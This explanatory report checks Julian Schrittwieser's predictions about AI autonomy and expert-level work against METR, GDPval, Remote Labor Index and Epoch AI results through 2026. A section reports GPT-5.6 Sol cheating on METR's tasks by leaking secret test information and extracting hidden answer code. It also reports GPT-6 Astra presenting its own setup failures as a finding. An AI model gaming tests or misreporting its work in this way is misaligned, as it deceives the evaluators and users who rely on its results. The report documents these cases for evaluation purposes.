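# Julian Schrittwieser's AI predictions for 2026 and 2027 and how they have held up

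## What did Schrittwieser predict, and on what evidence?

Julian Schrittwieser is an AI researcher who worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and on MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and video games without being given their rules. He later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so his forecasts include his own employer's products.

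In September 2025 Schrittwieser published a short essay on his personal website, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He forecast what AI models would be able to do by the middle of 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. He based the forecasts on two public studies. One, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. The other, OpenAI's GDPval, compares models' work with that of professionals.

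Schrittwieser opened by recalling the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists kept discussing the disease as something distant or local, though anyone who extended the curve of infections could see what was coming. He saw the same error in the talk of an AI "bubble" in 2025. People saw models make mistakes in programming or web design and concluded that models would never do such work well, although a few years earlier no model could do it at all. Others chatted with two successive models, noticed little difference and decided that progress had stalled. He proposed extrapolating from several years of measurements instead. However, an epidemic grows exponentially for a known reason, since each patient infects others, while the AI trends have no agreed explanation.

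Schrittwieser drew three predictions from what he called a "relatively conservative" extrapolation. By mid-2026, models would "be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)". Before the end of 2026, at least one model would "match the performance of human experts" across many industries. By the end of 2027, models would "frequently outperform experts on many tasks".

### METR's time horizon

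The eight-hour figure comes from METR's method of measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

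METR timed skilled professionals doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR used the typical time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) as a task's length, though its researchers had to estimate the length of some tasks themselves. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, then tried each task several times, and a program scored the results.

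Longer tasks defeat the agents more often. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives two numbers for each agent, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. With natural logarithms, this is h · 4^(−1/β), so the gap between the two horizons is wide when β is small, which means the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. In a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

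The horizons of the best models lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months; the revised version gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, and the researchers thought the trend might have sped up.

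Schrittwieser treated the models released after the study as a test of it, and concluded that the trend had held, with the newest models slightly above it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page which METR updates. Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes would have given roughly 86 minutes by then. His conclusion is fair, though one model is weak evidence. OpenAI gave METR's interval as 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes in its GPT-5 system card and described the result as consistent with the long-term trend. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) went a little further, saying that recent progress may have outpaced the long-term trend.

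METR gives several warnings about the number that matter for a prediction about working days. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore need only an hour or two for an eight-hour task, and running for eight hours does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. The people who set the times also lacked prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. METR therefore tells readers that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

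The tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic check, so this report calls them verifiable tasks. Agents did worse on the "messier" ones, such as those in a changing environment, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

### GDPval

Schrittwieser expected readers to object that progress in software, the field AI developers know best, might not carry over to the rest of the economy. In response, he cited GDPval, which OpenAI had released days earlier.

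*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of digital work. They include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. The tasks include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and often come with reference files to read first. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

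The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A single comparison took over an hour. A model's wins-or-ties rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The blinding was also imperfect, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name.

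Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate of wins or ties, at 47.6%. In a table on speed and cost, the paper lists GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, at 12.5% and GPT-5 at 39.0%. The table labels these figures "win rate", which the appendix defines as outright wins only, so it is unclear whether they include ties, as Claude's figure does. In its announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI wrote in one place that performance had more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and in another that it had more than tripled, which fits the paper's percentages.

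Schrittwieser read these results as a second case of the trend he had found in METR's data. He granted that GPT-5 could look like the start of a plateau, but attributed this to OpenAI having built it for consumers, and pointed to Claude Opus 4.1 as already close to the experts. But the "exponential" in his title describes only METR's data. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's models on GDPval as "roughly linear", and a percentage cannot keep doubling for long anyway.

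His prediction about matching experts does not depend on exponential progress, though. OpenAI's models gained about 26 points on GDPval in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. At that pace they would pass 50%, which counts as matching experts on GDPval, most of a year before his deadline of the end of 2026, and they would be near 70% by then. Claude Opus 4.1 was already less than three points short of 50%.

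A model could pass 50% on GDPval and still fall short of professionals in ordinary work. Each task gives the full brief at the start and allows one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or revise. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or dealing with other people. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, so that it had to work out where the data was and what form the answer should take. Models also scored best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The strongest models came near parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model scored low in some other sectors. Graders called roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and a win rate counts these the same as any other loss.

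### When the trend reaches eight hours

The eight-hour prediction is the only one of the three that follows from a calculation. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes in August 2025. Eight hours is 480 minutes, 3.5 times as long, which is about 1.8 doublings (log₂ 3.5). At seven months per doubling, that would take nearly 13 months, until late August 2026. Reaching eight hours by the end of June would require a doubling time of about six months.

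His date was about two months earlier than the trend he cited implied, so "relatively conservative" was not quite right. It was conservative only relative to the faster pace of recent models, since with a doubling time of four months the line crosses eight hours in March 2026. The confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues give for the long-run doubling time, 166 to 240 days, puts the crossing between early June and mid-October 2026, so mid-2026 is near the early end of that range.

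The starting point is less certain than the growth rate. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach eight hours in April 2027 if GPT-5's true horizon was 65 minutes, the bottom of its interval, or around the start of February 2026 if it was four and a half hours.

All of this assumes that success half the time is good enough. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, where the forum user tdko posted METR's results as they appeared. Going from 25 minutes to eight hours takes 4.3 doublings.

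| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches eight hours | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | late August 2026 | early February 2028 |
| 6 months | start of July 2026 | late September 2027 |
| 4 months | mid-March 2026 | January 2027 |

An 80% horizon of eight hours by the end of June 2026 would have required a doubling every two and a half months, far faster than anything in METR's long-run data. If Schrittwieser was extending the line he showed, he must have meant the 50% horizon.

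### What the wording leaves open

He did not say so, however, and readers who have not seen the graph are likely to understand the sentence differently. Someone who hires a person able to "autonomously work for full days" expects the work to be right much more than half the time. He also did not mention software in the sentence, although nearly all the evidence for it came from that field.

Schrittwieser discussed his predictions again in a podcast interview in October 2025. According to a commentator's summary, Learning Library's *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, he regards the time an agent can work without supervision as the measure closest to economic value, because people can then delegate longer pieces of work. On that view, the eight-hour figure matters because of delegation, which requires agents to succeed more than half the time. The summary also says he expects an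 AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize around 2027 or 2028. The commentator mixes in his own opinions, so the summary is weak evidence of what Schrittwieser meant, but it suggests that by "outperform experts" he meant more than improvements in routine office work.

"Match" is ambiguous because some comparisons end in ties. A model with a wins-or-ties rate of exactly 50% loses the other half of its comparisons, and since some of its own half are ties, it loses more often than it wins. Wins equal losses only when the wins-or-ties rate is (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of ties. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, that rate is 55%. "Many industries" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a good average over GDPval's nine sectors or a good score in most of them individually.

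The forecast for the end of 2027 is the vaguest. Models already beat professionals in a fair number of GDPval comparisons in September 2025, so on a generous reading of "frequently" and "many tasks", the forecast had come true before he made it. It needs a threshold to be worth checking, and the natural one is that the model wins more often than not. Whether it comes true also depends on which tasks count, and both studies include few judgment tasks, such as deciding what to research, which have no quick or automatic check.

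We therefore read each prediction in two ways. The loose reading stays close to the tests Schrittwieser cited, and the strict reading takes his words as an employer might understand them.

| Prediction | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full working days, by 30 June 2026 | A model has a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks | A model has an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours, and is about as reliable on day-long work outside software |
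| Matching experts, by 31 December 2026 | One model has a wins-or-ties rate of at least 50% on GDPval as a whole | One model does work as good as the professionals' in most of the industries tested, including work with incomplete instructions, revisions and other people |
| Outperforming experts, by 31 December 2027 | Graders prefer models' work outright in more than half of comparisons, on many kinds of well-specified task | Models usually beat experts at many tasks as these arise in real jobs, judgment tasks among them |

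## Could models work a full eight-hour day on their own by mid-2026?

The best models' 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks passed eight hours in February 2026, more than four months before Schrittwieser's deadline. The evidence on reliability and on work outside METR's tasks is much less favorable to his prediction.

### METR's measurements up to the deadline

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got more than halfway to eight hours. METR added the model to its chart in December 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. METR then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours.

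The new suite also raised GPT-5's horizon from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. From there, doubling every seven months reaches eight hours in mid-April 2026 instead of late August. Schrittwieser's date was conservative after all, though he could not have known that from the figures he had.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model with an estimate above eight hours. METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours on February 20, 2026, then lowered it to about 12 hours on March 3 after correcting a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that restrains extreme results. On May 8, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, all of it above eight hours.

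Progress was also faster than the long-run trend. The horizon grew from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, doubling every three and a half months. METR had found a similar pace before it measured Opus 4.6. On the new suite, the horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

### How firm the estimates are

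METR warns that its suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. A horizon estimate depends on tasks that a model sometimes fails, and the latest models fail few of METR's tasks. In April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them for new estimates in November.

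The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours, and could bring Mythos Preview's down from 16 hours to seven. Another of ErnestScribbler's corrections raises the horizons by 28% to 47% by taking into account people who tried and failed, whom METR's task lengths leave out.

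So Opus 4.6 probably had a true horizon above eight hours. How useful that is in practice depends on how the failures are spread. METR runs each agent six times on each task. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. It could do the other ten, but users could not count on it to succeed on any given attempt.

GPT-5's failures were easier to plan around. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could delegate those safely. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on few of the day-long tasks, so someone would have had to check most of its results.

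The 80% horizon is a better measure of this. If the ratio Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three to four hours. An 80% horizon of eight hours would require a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, which is beyond what METR's suite could reliably measure. The ratio comes from earlier models, so these estimates are rough, but they put even Mythos Preview well short of a reliable eight-hour day.

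### Cheating in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, was the last major model before the deadline, and METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

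METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

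Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the most relevant to a prediction about autonomous work because it counts cheating as failure, and a model that cheats on a task has not done the work. The figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But cheating is also a reason not to leave an agent alone for a day. METR caught it by flagging suspicious runs automatically and having several people check them, which few employers would do for routine work.

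### From long tasks to long working days

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs, so judging whether models can work for full days requires separate evidence.

There is good evidence that agents can complete very long projects when the goal is exact. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, which it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI guessed would take an engineer two to 17 weeks without AI help. This is far more than a day's work, but the case is unusually favorable. The agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original, so it can keep testing and correcting its work without asking anyone.

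In ordinary use at OpenAI, agents run for a daily average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. The total therefore does not show that any one agent did eight hours of useful work in a row. Similarly, in its own tests, METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

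METR is also cautious about generalizing its results to work outside its test suite. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Scores also dropped substantially when METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it, since code can pass every test and still be rejected by a colleague.

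### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Data from AI companies' own research offers a better check on the strict reading, because people there delegate real work and need the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finished such work without human intervention. The first two rows below show its figures for tasks of different lengths, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations from drawing METR's type of curve through those two success rates, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively.

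| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Even in October, more than three months after the deadline, OpenAI's agents failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person half a day to a full day. The implied 50% horizon was about the same as METR's first measurement for GPT-5 in August 2025, but it had been doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but did not become dependable on short ones.

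These estimates also have weaknesses. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks better. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

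Google's evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

The writer Ramez Naam has put the most emphasis on the contrast between these data and the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. That number can be converted into a METR horizon even for models that METR has not tested. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the models in use were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the estimate was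 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, close to the rough calculation above.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can score, which favors tidy problems over messy real work, even within computer science. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

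His multiples probably exaggerate the gap, mainly because METR and OpenAI may be basing their task times on different people. METR times newcomers to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, work that takes that person two and a quarter hours could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol all fall within that range. The same adjustment would cut Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% success to between twofold and sevenfold. The contractor comparison comes from a single organization's code, so it shows that the two sets of data could be consistent but doesn't prove that they are.

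The 80% level also exaggerates the gap because some tasks are impossible as given, an objection Naam himself lists. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, or for a fix to something that nobody can fix. If a tenth of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are, only a perfect agent reaches 80%, however short the tasks. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but OpenAI's researchers can't remove them from their work. Impossible tasks matter less at the 50% level, where the gap is also smaller. METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures. The true gap is probably wider, since OpenAI's researchers were likely using newer models by October.

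Anthropic's agents may do better than OpenAI's and Google's. Naam also considers this objection, but Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check it.

These replies weaken Naam's claim that the benchmark charts are wrong, but they do little to support the strict reading of Schrittwieser's prediction. An employer who wants to hand over a day's work measures the day by what their own experienced staff can do, and also has to deal with the impossible requests.

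### Verdict on the two readings

On the loose reading, the prediction came true early, with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mythos Preview's result in May was stronger evidence. Errors in the human times could still bring either model below eight hours, but the most likely values are well above that. GPT-5.6 Sol is also above eight hours under METR's standard scoring.

On the strict reading, the prediction failed by a wide margin. The best estimate of an 80% horizon at the deadline is about half a working day, and it applies only to tidy software tasks with automatic checks. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing most of the half-day to full-day tasks in real AI research, even though that work is largely the kind of programming agents do best. There is no comparable measurement for work outside software, and METR's results give little reason to expect agents to be as reliable there.

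## Has any model matched human experts across many industries in 2026?

Models passed 50% on GDPval before 2026 began, and by April the best matched or beat professionals in about 85% of comparisons. On two tests that more closely resemble paid work, no model has reached the professionals' level.

### GDPval scores after September 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, less than three months after Schrittwieser's essay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), it had a wins-or-ties rate of 70.9% and was the company's first model at or above the level of human experts. At least one other company's model had probably reached that level already, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 60% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 54%, and both came out in November.

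If OpenAI's models had kept improving at their earlier pace, they would have reached a score near 70% at the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 reached that level a year early. It had some tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, which may explain part of the jump.

GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three companies therefore had models above 50%, though all the figures come from OpenAI, which also designed the test.

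OpenAI's tables separate wins from ties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but give only the combined rate for later models. The ties and losses below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Wins or ties | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | – | – | 17.0% |
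| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | – | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – | – | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | – | – | 32.7% |

More than half of GPT-5.2's 32-point gain over GPT-5 came from ties. In an update presented at the ICLR conference, Patwardhan and colleagues call a wins-or-ties rate of 50% the "parity line". But a model at that rate with as many ties as GPT-5.2 Thinking would win only 29% of its comparisons. It would need a rate of 60.6% to win as often as it lost, and 71.1% to win half of all comparisons.

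GPT-5.2 Thinking won just under half of its comparisons outright, far more than it lost. The Pro version, which uses more computing on each answer, won 60%. GPT-5.5 probably also won more than half, because it would fall short only if about 35% or more of its comparisons were ties.

None of these announcements gives scores by industry, but if every task counts equally, GPT-5.5's overall score implies that it equalled or beat the professionals at least half the time in at least seven of GDPval's nine sectors. Eight sectors have five occupations each and retail has four, with the same number of tasks per occupation. A sector with five occupations therefore makes up 11.4% of the test, and a model has to lose more than half of that, or 5.7% of all comparisons, to fall below 50% there. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of all comparisons, enough to fall below 50% in two sectors at most. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost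 enough that it could have fallen below 50% in as many as five.

The newest models are harder to compare with human experts. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, include no GDPval scores. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, set a record on GDPval-AA. But GDPval-AA is a separate version of the test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

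### Objections to reading GDPval as expert parity

OpenAI describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified" work. In one published task, for example, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii who has to produce a PDF guide to handling reservations. It receives one document that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots. The part of the job that requires knowing the club's systems is already done, so the model only has to present the material clearly.

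OpenAI lists the clear instructions and the single attempt as limits of the test, and gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. Occupations qualified for the test if at least 60% of their tasks involved no physical work, so up to 40% of a nurse's or concierge's tasks may fall outside it.

A win doesn't always mean the work is ready to use. One grader wrote that a GPT-5.2 result looked like the product of a professional company with staff, but still found minor errors to correct. Appearance also affects the grades. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points through changes to its prompts and setup that also reduced formatting faults.

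In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho considered GDPval the best candidate for a leading indicator of job automation but thought it had failed as one. Models had beaten the human baseline within months, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Like Naam, Ho blamed benchmark designers' preference for tidy tasks that are quick to score.

The point about economic effects is weak evidence, since GPT-5.2 was only eight weeks old and firms take much longer than that to reorganize their work. The explanation doesn't fully fit GDPval either, because people grade it by hand. But Ho was right that its tasks are unusually tidy, and he tried three pieces of his own work to see what difference this made:

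- Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site ran, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, moved an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. It copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

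Ho picked tasks that he expected to be difficult and spent less than an hour on each, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the three failures. But they show that a model can beat professionals on GDPval and still be unable to publish a newsletter, a task that takes Ho about two hours.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to GDPval in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think fields shouldn't be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's impact will be concentrated in a few valuable ones. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out. But GDPval's breadth is an advantage for testing a prediction about "many industries". A low score on very hard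 tasks also doesn't show that models are below experts unless experts do better on the same tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. A tie counts as a success, as on GDPval.

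The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better test conditions account for some of this rise. These three models had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticized the work as a demanding client would, so that the first could improve it.

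In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Anthropic's product page doesn't say who graded the work, which could affect the scores a lot. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice their scores from human graders. But Anthropic's table has Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, only slightly above the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5, so the grading in Anthropic's table was probably not much more lenient than the human graders'.

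Fable 5.2's score is a large improvement in 13 months, but the professional's work was still better on nearly three projects in five. Failures by earlier models show what graders object to. One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked good at first, but graders saw that the prongs were crude when they examined them.

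The index has its own bias toward visual and multimedia work. It can show that models fall short of professionals in those fields, but it is little evidence of how they compare with nurses or compliance officers.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI turned Ho's experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Models attempt tasks that Epoch AI's staff often do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and have to find the context they need and use the right tools. Epoch AI grades the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% means that it would be fine to hand the task over to the model.

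*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top in the October 2026 round, with 65% on average. Neither model completed any task to the required standard. The authors warn that 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because it may have met mainly the easier requirements.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low but should notice the mistake before writing up the results. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

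Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so here too, strong benchmark results didn't carry over to real work.

Epoch AI is a single small research organization, and it judges the work by its own taste. The test also gets harder as models improve, because Epoch AI removes tasks that they can do. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. A finding that no model passes any remaining task is therefore weaker evidence of the models' limits than it sounds.

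### How the results can all be right

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap doesn't come from comparing newer models with older ones. Project length doesn't explain it either, because success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. For the same reason, METR's time horizon doesn't work as a measure of this kind of job.

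The type of work is a better explanation. GDPval deliverables are largely documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Making a 3D model or an animation usually requires working in graphical software and checking the result by eye. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use the area where agents are weakest. Epoch AI noted in February that METR's time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. Agents have since improved at such work, which may partly explain why Remote Labor Index scores have risen so fast.

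Epoch AI's tasks are closer to GDPval's in form, since most of them end in a chart, a text or some code. The difference between the two lies partly in the missing context and partly in the scoring. GDPval compares a model's work with one professional's attempt, which may be flawed, while Epoch AI passes only work that meets every requirement. If a model's report met 85% of a client's requirements and a professional's met 80%, the model would win on GDPval, but both reports would fail Epoch AI's test. Many human first drafts would probably fail it too. GDPval is therefore the fairer test of whether models match people, and Epoch AI's is the better guide to whether an employer can stop checking the models' work.

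### Verdict as of December 6, 2026

On the loose reading, the prediction came true by December 2025, more than a year early. It also holds under a stricter use of the same test, since GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons outright and GPT-5.5 reached 50% in at least seven of the nine sectors.

On the strict reading, the prediction has not come true. The best score on real freelance projects is 41.3%, and the strongest models available in November failed at Epoch AI's ordinary office work. Neither test covers health care or government, so the prediction is unproven in those fields rather than refuted. But the strict reading requires good evidence from most industries, and there is none so far.

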